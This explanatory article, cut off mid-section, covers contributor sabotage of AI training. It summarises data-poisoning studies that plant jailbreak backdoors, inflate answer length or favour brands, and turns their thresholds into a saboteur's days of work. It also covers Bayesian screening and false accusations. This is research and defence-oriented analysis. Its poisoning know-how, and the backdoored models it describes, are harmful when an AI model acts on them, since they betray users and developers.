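# Finding one saboteur among the people who train an AI system, without accusing the innocent

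## Who trains AI systems by hand, and what would sabotage by one of them look like?

AI developers train their models partly on work that people do by hand. Paid workers write examples of good answers, choose between a model's answers, and write checklists for grading further answers. A contributor is anyone who supplies this material, and a saboteur is a contributor who deliberately corrupts it to harm the model. Large projects have thousands of contributors, many of whom work through intermediary companies, so a developer knows most of them only through records of what they chose or wrote and how long it took. Statisticians have faced a similar problem in hospitals, where the kind of calculation that might have exposed a murderous doctor has also helped to convict innocent nurses.

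Direct testimony of sabotage by contributors is scarce. One example appears in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article for the technology site 404 Media. A contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor also admitted to choosing at random without paying attention, and doubted that any of it made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. This is one anonymous person's account. It is also not evidence of sabotage at OpenAI, because Cox presented the contractor separately from the three others who described OpenAI's projects.

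Most of the article is about a more common offence, using AI to do the work. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Two of the three contractors in the article who worked on those projects said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, told Cox that it removes people as soon as it confirms they used AI for a task.

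Some contractors review the work of others. Their written instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text and very quick completion, and they must judge the overall pattern, never a single clue. They must also keep their reasons from the person they suspect, since someone who knows the clues can hide more easily. The ban on detectors seems wise, but it is harder to assess how the other rules affect the risk of a false accusation. A practised writer who likes dashes may also work fast, so several clues can have one innocent cause, and a person who never learns what the clues were cannot point this out.

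### How a person's choice becomes a model's behaviour

Contributors start with a model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. They train it further to give useful answers.

The simplest thing they supply is a demonstration, an example of the behaviour the developer wants. A contributor writes the answer an ideal assistant would give. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each successive word of that answer more probable, and after many demonstrations the model produces similar answers. Training adjusts the model in the same way when a demonstration is bad.

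A preference comparison takes less effort. The contributor sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better. No developer can pay people to judge every answer a model will ever write, so it trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict what contributors would pick. The reward model gives every answer a score, r, and a standard formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

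P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the contributors' actual picks as closely as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the main model's original behavior.

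The formula lends some support to the doubts of Cox's anonymous contractor. Suppose a thousand people compare the same two answers, and honest contributors prefer A nine times in ten. The scores settle about 2.20 apart. If one of the thousand always picks B, the gap shrinks to 2.19. If a hundred always pick B, it shrinks to 1.45, and if those hundred choose at random, it shrinks to 1.82, so A stays ahead in every case. But real projects seldom collect a thousand opinions on one pair of answers. Often only one person or a handful judge each pair, and the averaging happens across similar questions. This protects a subject with thousands of comparisons much better than one with a few dozen.

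Some developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, the model learns directly from the comparisons. For each comparison, the procedure works out how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, does the same for the rejected answer, and adjusts the model to widen the difference. DPO keeps the formula above but replaces the score r(A) with β log(π(A)/π₀(A)), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from π₀. A developer with a separate reward model can test its scores for oddities before using them to train the main model. DPO removes that check, so a reversed choice affects the model immediately.

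Written grading rules are the newest of these materials to become a large business. Models learned to code so well by trial and error in large part because software can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write grading rules for such work. One of them, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. In training, a grading model can score an answer against each point on such a list, and the total serves as the reward.

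### What people still do in 2026

Much of the human work is still plain rating. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT conversations, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of contractors rate the replies and criticise faults such as flattering the user. The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images* describes contractors who look at images from Microsoft's Copilot assistant and choose the one that best fits a user's request. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, researchers held more than fifty long interviews with data workers, nearly all of whom were writing prompts, evaluating a model's outputs or doing similar work on language models.

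The growth, though, has been in expert work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), the data company Scale AI began with many contractors who labelled text and images, and gradually brought in better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) described contractors who based tasks on their own work experience, in fields from animal husbandry to commercial flying. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

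AI now does much of the routine judging. Automatic tests mark code and mathematics, and models judge answers against written principles or human-written checklists. Contributors sometimes help train the systems that could replace them. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, states that the contracting firm GlobalLogic appeared to be using its human raters to train a Google system that would rate responses automatically. Developers publish too little for outsiders to know what share of feedback still comes from people.

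This shift gives a saboteur fewer openings, because the developer needs fewer human ratings, but some of those that remain could do more damage. A single rating is one of many, whereas a grading rule written by one expert may be applied by a machine to thousands of answers. A human rating that helps to train an automatic rater can likewise affect many later scores. The reviewers who check the work of people like Katya therefore matter more than they would if each judgment counted only once.

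### Four kinds of bad record

When a contributor's ratings disagree with everyone else's, or their demonstrations are poor, there are four possible explanations. One is sabotage, and the other three involve no intent to harm the model.

Carelessness is the most ordinary explanation for bad work, and the contributor's employer often shares the blame. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which drew on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews, found that 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The sample is small, and a union with a stake in the subject helped to gather it. Similarly, the sociologist Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in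 It)*, quoted the newspaper's finding that ten of Google's AI trainers had grown disillusioned as their deadlines tightened. A hurried rater who lacks the background for a question will make long runs of mistakes, and when those runs occur will depend on which tasks the rater is assigned.

Workers who cheat to save effort do so deliberately, but their aim is to get paid. The contractor who showed Cox the termination letter spoke of needing "a little boost". Such a worker wants the work to pass inspection, so it tends to be smooth, plausible and rather like everyone else's. The cheating damages the training data because the developer paid for human judgement and received a model's output.

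A record that shows honest disagreement may have nothing wrong with it. After Mercor's first project ended, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and users who seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Part of her job was to decide whether the tone was suitable, and two conscientious people can disagree about that. A nurse who persistently rejects reassuring medical answers that ninety laypeople have approved will also disagree with the majority, but her record may be the most valuable in the set.

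Sabotage differs from careless rating in its purpose, which the ratings don't record. Cox's anonymous contractor said they were sometimes inattentive and sometimes hostile, and their random choices would occasionally have landed on the worst answer anyway, so a bad rating from them could have been careless or deliberate. Motive doesn't help much to identify a saboteur either, because a third to a half of the workforce may share the same grievance. In the survey, 52% of workers believed that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% that they were training it to replace their own. "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us," one of OpenAI's contractors told Business Insider.

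Saboteurs can also have different aims. The contractor in Cox's article wanted general degradation, a model that is somewhat worse at everything. Such an attack has to outweigh all the honest work on the same subjects, and if it succeeds, the developer's ordinary tests should show a decline. A targeted change is narrower. The model might give false answers on one topic or favour one company's products, but it behaves normally otherwise. A backdoor is narrower still, because the behaviour appears only when a particular cue is present, such as an unusual phrase in the user's message. Ordinary tests will probably not include the cue. The easiest thing to measure about a contributor is their overall agreement with other contributors, and this measure is best suited to catching general degradation, the crudest of these attacks.

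### An insider who was not a contributor

Discussions of sabotaged training often cite a 2024 case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance dismissed an intern that August, and social media posts then alleged losses of up to $10 million. The case differs from the sabotage described above because the intern, Tian Keyu, was a researcher with access to colleagues' machines and programs, so he did not need to get bad examples past anyone.

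网易's *还原田柯宇事件* (2026), a reconstruction by the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that a video model called Goku began to fail in May 2024, two or three times a week at first and every two or three hours by June. More than a hundred people, including Tian, joined a group chat to find the fault. They stress-tested the machines, inspected training images by eye and came to suspect one another's work. At one point they considered a solar storm as the cause. On 30 July, members of the team found altered code on one machine by chance. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a document by people involved. According to that document, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged into it, and a search of Tian's own directory the next day turned up many files that seemed designed to disrupt training.

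Tian admits that he interfered, but the scale and motive are disputed. He says he intervened manually about five times over roughly ten days, and that his target was an intern who had been stopping other people's programs. His former colleagues, three of whom signed the document by name, say the disruption hit two projects over four months. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still open in October 2026. The company itself called the rumoured losses greatly exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026).

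Altered code and a login record led the team to Tian, which months of studying training results had not done. A contributor who deliberately picks the worse of two answers leaves neither kind of evidence, because a corrupt rating has the same form as an honest one.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A developer that screens its contributors can miss a saboteur or accuse an innocent worker. Missing a saboteur harms the developer, which gets a worse model than it paid for, and users, who have no way of knowing. It also harms honest colleagues, as the mutual suspicion at ByteDance shows.

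A false accusation harms the worker most. In the American survey, the median wage was $15 an hour, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial obligations, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Many are in no position to dispute an accusation. Katya never learned whose AI she was training, and she lost her first project within days, through no fault of her own, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. The developer loses little by wrongly dismissing one contractor, because tens of thousands of others are available through the same supplier. It may lose something it would have wanted, such as the nurse's dissent, but that loss will go unrecorded.

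This imbalance gives companies a reason to flag people readily, meaning to mark their records as unusual enough to look into. A flag does the company little harm, but if saboteurs are rare, most flags may fall on people who did nothing wrong. Any case for tolerating that has to depend on how much harm one undetected saboteur can do.

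## How much damage can one contributor do?

The damage one contributor can do depends on how much of the training data has to be bad before a model changes, and on how much of that data the contributor supplies. Researchers study the first factor through data poisoning, in which they deliberately corrupt part of a training set, train a model on it and examine what the model then does. They usually edit a finished dataset, so they can change any item in it, not just those that a single contributor would receive.

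### What bad comparisons can do

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a saboteur with the same job as the contributors to a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each contributor wrote prompts and chose between two answers to each one. The saboteur used both tasks to plant a backdoor, so that a secret cue in a prompt would make the model answer harmful requests it normally refuses.

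Rando and Tramèr first trained reward models built on Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With clean data, the smaller one gave the safer answer a higher score in 73% of test pairs. They then corrupted 212 of the comparisons, or 0.5%. The reward model did as well as before on ordinary prompts, but when the cue was present its accuracy fell to 42.5%, so it usually scored the harmful answer higher. With 5% corrupted, accuracy fell to 28%.

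The finished model was much harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were bad. This is probably because the saboteur helps to train only the reward model, and the main model learns from that model's scores in a second stage. A corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the main model writes one, and a model that starts out fairly harmless seldom will. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the process tolerates bad labels because honest contributors disagree so often. Repeating the second stage and confining the backdoor to a single harmful topic brought the threshold down to 3%. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the saboteur's prompts in the second stage.

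A saboteur could also have a less alarming goal, such as making a model long-winded, which costs customers money because AI companies charge by the length of the text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *RLHFPoison*. Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the choices in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. The resulting LLaMA-7B model gave a longer answer than a clean one on 73% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86. The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%.

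*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a more powerful attacker, who added new comparisons containing machine-written answers that praised or criticised one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The additions equalled 1% of one public dataset and 4.6% of another. In each of three rounds, the main model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest. *Best-of-Venom* counts 18 of 24 attacks as successes, meaning that the planted opinion kept spreading and reached at least 10% of answers. Praise spread more easily than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, whatever the question, which a tester would surely notice. The attacker's answers also went into the demonstrations, so the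 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bad comparisons.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the smallest share in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They used 30,000 comparisons and a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Their attacker could only reverse existing choices, and tried to promote the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. Reversing 0.3% of the choices, about 90, was enough for the reward model to rank that answer above the others every time. They also ran the full training with a randomly chosen answer as the target. A clean model picked that answer less than 1% of the time, compared with 93% when 1% of choices were reversed and 99% when 5% were. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost.

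Wu and colleagues could corrupt a finished model with 1%, while Rando and Tramèr needed 5%, because making a model favour one particular answer is a far smaller change than making it drop its refusals on every subject. Wu and colleagues also tried the same kind of attack on simulated robots, where success varied a great deal. In two of the three robot tasks, reversing 10% of the choices promoted the target only a little more than half the time.

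### Training without a reward model

DPO doesn't use a reward model, so it lacks the second stage that protected Rando and Tramèr's models. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think* (Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024) found that a backdoor could succeed under DPO with 0.5% of the data corrupted, if the attacker chose the most influential examples. It estimated that training with a reward model required 4% or more. *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested many models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of data corrupted and the size of the effect. Larger models were not reliably more resistant.

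Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, started from the 5% of choices that RankPoison reversed and searched for a smaller set of reversals that would teach a model the same thing. They needed 8% to 13% fewer reversals in a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons. In one of about 161,000 they needed 20% to 30% fewer, but the answers also lengthened less. They found no reduction in a dataset of under 4,000. So an attacker who already holds the entire labelled dataset can cut 5% to between 3.5% and 4.6%, a modest gain.

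Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a minimum for a simplified form of DPO, in which a model's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of each answer. Training settles where the pulls of all the comparisons balance. Suppose a saboteur has a particular model in mind. At that point the honest data still pull away from it, with a total strength written ‖g†‖ (the length of the gradient, the direction in which training would move the model next). Reversing one choice changes the total pull by a fixed amount, which is never more than 2β, where β is the constant in the DPO formula. The reversals together have to cancel the honest pull, so

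number of reversed choices ≥ ‖g†‖ / 2β

If β is 0.1 and the honest pull is 60, for example, no attack with fewer than 300 reversals can succeed. A real attack would probably need more, because few comparisons push in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack of a given size can work. They tested their methods on subsets of 50 and 401 real comparisons. In each test they planted an attack and checked whether they could recover it, so the results don't show how large a realistic attack would have to be.

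The formula suggests why some attacks should get harder as a dataset grows while others don't. Every honest comparison that contradicts the saboteur's aim adds to the pull against it. If the aim is to make a model worse at everything, nearly all the honest comparisons contradict it, so the saboteur has to corrupt a roughly constant share of the dataset. But honest contributors never use the cue that triggers a backdoor, so their comparisons give little evidence of what the model should do when it appears.

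### Bad demonstrations

The evidence on demonstrations fits this reasoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports work by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Its largest experiment concerns pretraining, the initial training on text that comes mostly from the public web. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a simple backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish when a cue appeared in its input. At every size, 250 bad documents were enough to plant the backdoor, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

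Contributors don't write pretraining documents, so the smaller experiments in the same paper matter more for them. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 demonstrations, some of which taught it to switch from English to German at a cue. In all three sets, 50 to 90 bad demonstrations were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about 17% more bad demonstrations to reach 80% success.

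A more dangerous backdoor, which made models comply with harmful requests, followed the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate benchmark, *BackdoorLLM* (2024), reports similar results. A backdoor of this kind succeeded 83% of the time with 100 bad examples and 88% with 400, and the rate rose little after the first 200.

These counts depend on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues changed how strongly each example adjusted GPT-3.5-turbo, a setting the developer would normally control, the number needed for the German backdoor ranged from 20 to 90. Further training also weakened the backdoors. About a hundred examples that targeted the German backdoor directly, by answering German questions in English, cut its success rate to below 30%, and a long run of clean training nearly removed the backdoor for harmful requests from Llama. A developer who trains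 a model to refuse harmful requests is already doing something similar against that kind of backdoor, but might never train against a slight preference for one company's products. Souly and colleagues also note that Hubinger and colleagues, in their 2024 work on "sleeper agents", found backdoors more persistent in larger models.

Rando and Tramèr's results seem to conflict with this. When they put corrupted answers only into the demonstrations, even at 5% and 10%, the model did not learn to drop its refusals on new subjects. Souly and colleagues' models, however, complied with harmful questions they had not seen in training. Souly and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions well, and they contrasted refusals without the cue with full answers when it was present. That could explain the difference, but neither team tested it. It seems safest to say that fewer than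 a hundred bad demonstrations can be enough in favourable conditions.

Gibberish and German are easy to measure but would do little damage. The harm could be greater in a model that acts on a user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. The article is about the supply chain, where a developer takes a whole dataset or model from someone else, which gives an attacker far more control than a contributor has.

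### From a share to working days

Suppose a project collects 100,000 comparisons and a contributor judges 60 a day, or one every eight minutes. The published shares then convert into one person's working time as follows.

| Effect | Corrupted share | Comparisons | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model ranks one chosen answer first (Wu and colleagues) | 0.3% | 300 | 5 |
| Backdoor in the reward model only (Rando and Tramèr) | 0.5% | 500 | 8 |
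| Backdoor under DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5% | 500 | 8 |
| Finished model picks one chosen answer 93% of the time (Wu and colleagues) | 1% | 1,000 | 17 |
| Longer answers under DPO, with the fewest reversals (Kusaka and colleagues) | 3.5–4.6% | 3,480–4,590 | 58–77 |
| Backdoor in the finished model (Rando and Tramèr) | 5% | 5,000 | 83 |
| Longer answers after full training (Wang and colleagues) | 5% | 5,000 | 83 |

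Based on these figures, a saboteur could corrupt a reward model within two weeks, while most changes to a finished model would take months. Demonstrations take longer to write, but a saboteur needs fewer of them. Someone who writes ten short demonstrations a day would produce 90 in nine days. If each took hours, as the tasks on Katya's project at Mercor did, and the person finished two a day, writing 90 would take 45 days.

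The table is based on the assumption that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is corrupt. If it depends on the number of corrupt examples instead, some attacks take less work than the table suggests. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 comparisons, or 35 days of work, and Wu and colleagues' 0.3% was about 90, or a day and a half. For comparisons, the limited evidence suggests that the share matters more. Training twice on data that was 3% corrupt exposed Rando and Tramèr's model to more bad prompts than training once at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. Yang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Nika and others that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. So the day counts in the table are probably about right for a set of 100,000 comparisons, and would be ten times as high for a set of a million.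 For backdoors planted through demonstrations, the number of corrupt examples is a better guide than the share.

The amount of work one person can get is also limited. If a thousand people share the 100,000 comparisons equally, each judges 100 of them, and a saboteur runs out of items before the end of the second day, having corrupted 0.1% of the data. In a smaller workforce, each person can corrupt a larger share. Wu and colleagues point to a public dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs written by only 70 people. Each supplied 1.4% on average, which is more than several of the attacks in the table require. Four people working together could have corrupted nearly 6%.

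### The items that reach one person

The main reason to distrust these percentages is that the attackers in many of these experiments searched the whole dataset for the most useful items to corrupt, which a contributor cannot do.

The difference is largest for the 0.3% result. Wu and colleagues explain that their dataset contains many near-identical answers, so an attacker who can see all of it can reverse only the choices relevant to the target. Suppose 300 comparisons out of 100,000 are relevant. A contributor who judges 300 randomly assigned comparisons over five days can expect to make about one useful reversal, and even someone who supplied 1.4% of the data would make only about four. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers with partial knowledge and found that success fell fairly slowly, but those tests used robot and video-game tasks, not language models.

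Wang and colleagues measured more directly how much it matters which choices are reversed. Reversing a random 5% of choices, from among those where the longer answer had lost, made the average answer 16% longer, compared with 36% when RankPoison selected the choices. Random reversal is closer to what a contributor could do, and it had almost half the effect. It also nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, to 13.7%, which would make the sabotage easier to notice. A contributor could reverse choices only on items where the shorter answer deserved to win. If those were half of the items, the 83 days in the table would become 166.

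Choosing which items to corrupt mattered much less for Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, since corrupting random items affected the reward model about as much as corrupting the most harmful conversations. Their attacker could write prompts, an advantage that someone who only rates ready-made pairs doesn't have. Contributors who write demonstrations have a similar advantage, because they write the answer and often the question too. The people best placed to plant a backdoor are therefore those who write material, and they are also the better-paid experts whom developers increasingly hire.

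Random assignment is a simplification, because companies send medical questions to nurses and flying questions to pilots. One specialist may therefore judge a large part of the data that teaches the model about a narrow subject. If three pharmacists equally split a project's 200 comparisons about one drug, each judges a third of the evidence about that drug but less than 0.1% of the whole dataset.

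These experiments give Cox's anonymous contractor more reason to doubt that choosing the worst answers made much difference. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, even a clean reward model disagreed with the human choice in about a quarter of test pairs, so training already works despite much disagreement. A saboteur with a narrow aim and the freedom to write their own material is a more serious threat.

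None of these experiments involved corrupting a written grading rule, so the percentages and day counts don't apply to contributors who write such rules.

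## Why does an accurate test flag mostly innocent people?

A contributor who writes demonstrations may need only a few weeks to plant a backdoor, so a developer has some reason to screen everyone who works on its models. Suppose exactly one of its 10,000 contributors is a saboteur, and the developer can run a statistical test on each person's record. The test flags 90% of saboteurs (its sensitivity) and 1% of innocent contributors (its false positive rate). This is a good test by the standards of current research. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), which looks for reviewers of scientific papers who secretly cooperate, takes a false positive rate below 1% as confirmation that its methods are sound.

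The test will probably catch the saboteur, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent contributors. On average, the list of flagged people contains 0.9 saboteurs and 100 innocent people, so each person on it has about a 0.9% chance of being guilty. A developer that dismissed everyone on the list would dismiss about 100 honest workers and still have a 10% chance of missing the saboteur.

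### Bayes' rule

The calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. Write P(flag | guilty) for the probability of a flag if the person is guilty, and P(guilty | flag) for the probability of guilt if the person has a flag. There are two ways to work out how often guilt and a flag occur together. One starts from the guilty people and the other from the flagged people, and they must agree:

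P(guilty) × P(flag | guilty) = P(flag) × P(guilty | flag)

The same is true of innocence:

P(innocent) × P(flag | innocent) = P(flag) × P(innocent | flag)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(flag):

P(guilty | flag) / P(innocent | flag) = (P(guilty) / P(innocent)) × (P(flag | guilty) / P(flag | innocent))

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of guilt after the test. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate, the share of saboteurs in the pool. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. So

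posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The posterior odds are therefore 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which again gives a probability of 0.9%. The flag is strong evidence because it makes guilt about ninety times as likely as before, but the probability of guilt is still low because it started at one in ten thousand.

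Changing only the number of saboteurs gives very different results from the same test.

| Saboteurs among 10,000 | Saboteurs flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the people a test flags are innocent. The test gives the right answer for 99% of contributors, but a rule that called everyone innocent would be right for 99.99% of them. Flynt (2026) found a related problem in *OrgForge-IT*, which tested how well ten language models detected disloyal or negligent staff in a simulated company. Models with identical accuracy scores for their final verdicts differed by two orders of magnitude in how often they raised an alarm about normal behaviour.

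### Lie detectors for laboratory staff

The same arithmetic applies to the lie detector tests that the US Department of Energy began giving to scientists at its weapons laboratories. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether such tests could find spies and saboteurs among the laboratories' staff. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate during questioning. Liars tend to react more strongly than truthful people, but the two groups' scores overlap, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person fails.

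The Council measured accuracy with an index, A, which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The Council then calculated how a test with A = 0.90 would perform on two imaginary groups of 10,000 people. One group was employees, 10 of whom were spies, and the other was criminal suspects, half of whom were guilty.

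| Sensitivity | Spies caught (of 10) | Innocent employees flagged | Guilty suspects caught (of 5,000) | Innocent suspects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 2,500 | 170 |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 1,000 | 19 |

At the most sensitive setting, 83% of the suspects who fail are guilty, compared with 0.5% of the employees who fail. Raising the threshold cuts the number of innocent employees who fail from 1,598 to 39, but eight of the ten spies then pass. The last row also shows that overall accuracy can mislead, because the test is right about 99.5% of employees even though it misses most of the spies.

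The Council compared such outcomes using a "false positive index", the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught, which is the inverse of the posterior odds of guilt. For the 10,000 contributors it is 111. The National Research Council's *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the same report, tabulates the index for many combinations, so we can see the effect of changing one factor at a time. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a sensitivity of 80% and a poor test (A = 0.60), the index is 741. A much better test (A = 0.90) reduces it to 208. Lowering that better test's sensitivity to 20% reduces it further, to 20. If the sensitivity instead stays at 80% and the base rate rises to 1 in 2, the index falls from 208 to 0.21.

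The National Research Council therefore called the base rate "by far the most important" of the three factors. It matters most because it varies far more than the other two, not because Bayes' rule gives it special weight. The base rate is roughly a thousand times higher in a group of suspects than in an ordinary workforce, and no improvement in lie detection has come close to that. It would matter much less if a test flagged only one innocent person in a million.

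Real polygraphs are probably worse than the one in the table. The 57 studies that the National Research Council relied on all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and the Council expected polygraphs to be less accurate in general screening. It concluded that they were not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed later research on the most disputed form of the test and found that the quality of the studies had changed little and that the Council's conclusions still stood.

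### When something is known to have happened

The same flag implies a different probability of guilt when a developer is screening employees than when it is testing suspects after finding evidence of sabotage. The National Research Council considered a weaker test, with A = 0.80 and a sensitivity of 50%. If other evidence already makes a suspect 50% likely to be guilty, failing the test raises that to 81%. If the test is used to screen staff with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a person who fails has a 0.4% chance of being guilty.

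Suppose three pharmacists judged all of a project's comparisons about one drug, and the developer has solid evidence that exactly one of them corrupted the work on purpose. Before any test, the odds are 2 to 1 against each being guilty. If the test from the first example flags one of them, the odds become 45 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of 98%. The same result meant a 0.9% probability of guilt for a contributor picked out of 10,000 by routine screening.

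That depends on knowing that somebody did it. If the model gives bad answers about the drug, the cause may be a confusing instruction or an honest mistake. If the developer puts the chance of sabotage at one in ten, each pharmacist starts with a probability of one in thirty, and a flag raises the flagged pharmacist's probability to about 76%. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) describe both uncertainties in hospitals in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society. In most murder inquiries the police know that there was a murder and have to find out who did it, but when a hospital has an unusual number of deaths, there may have been no crime. The team at ByteDance was in the same position for months, with a failing model and no proof that anyone had interfered with it.

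The test must also use evidence that wasn't already used to narrow the list of suspects. If the developer suspects the pharmacists because of odd ratings about the drug, and the test then flags one of them for those same ratings, the developer has counted the same evidence twice.

Even when the list of suspects is short, a weak test can flag mostly innocent people. In September 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported on an investigation into leaks to journalists. The leaks concerned weapons stockpiles, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Suppose one of the fifty was responsible, and the polygraph catches half of liars and wrongly fails 12% of truthful people, roughly the figures for the Council's weaker test. About six innocent people would fail, and each person who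 failed would have about an 8% chance of being the source. That is far higher than 0.4%, but too low to justify ending a career. If the source was not among the fifty, everyone who failed would be innocent.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

A flagged contributor has a 99.1% chance of being innocent, even though an innocent contributor has only a 1% chance of being flagged. People can easily mistake the 1% for the chance that a flagged contributor is innocent. This mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if a person is innocent with the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence. Green and colleagues illustrate the fallacy by pointing out that nearly every dog has four legs, but most animals with four legs are not dogs.

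In court the mistake usually involves a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Green and colleagues give the example of Sally Clark, whom prosecutors accused of killing her two babies. A medical witness put the probability that both had died naturally at one in 73 million. Statisticians have criticised the figure, but even a correct one would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Mothers who murder two of their babies are also extremely rare, and the court needed to compare how likely the two explanations were. The same confusion occurs in trials of nurses.

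A p-value is not enough to apply Bayes' rule, which also requires knowing how often a guilty person would produce the same result. If saboteurs seldom produce a particular odd record, finding one is poor evidence of sabotage, even if it rarely occurs by chance. When the prior odds are low enough, even strong evidence may not overcome them. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a given medical practitioner murders patients at around one in millions. A cluster of deaths could be a million times more probable if the practitioner is a murderer, and coincidence might still be the more likely explanation.

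### Testing many people, many times

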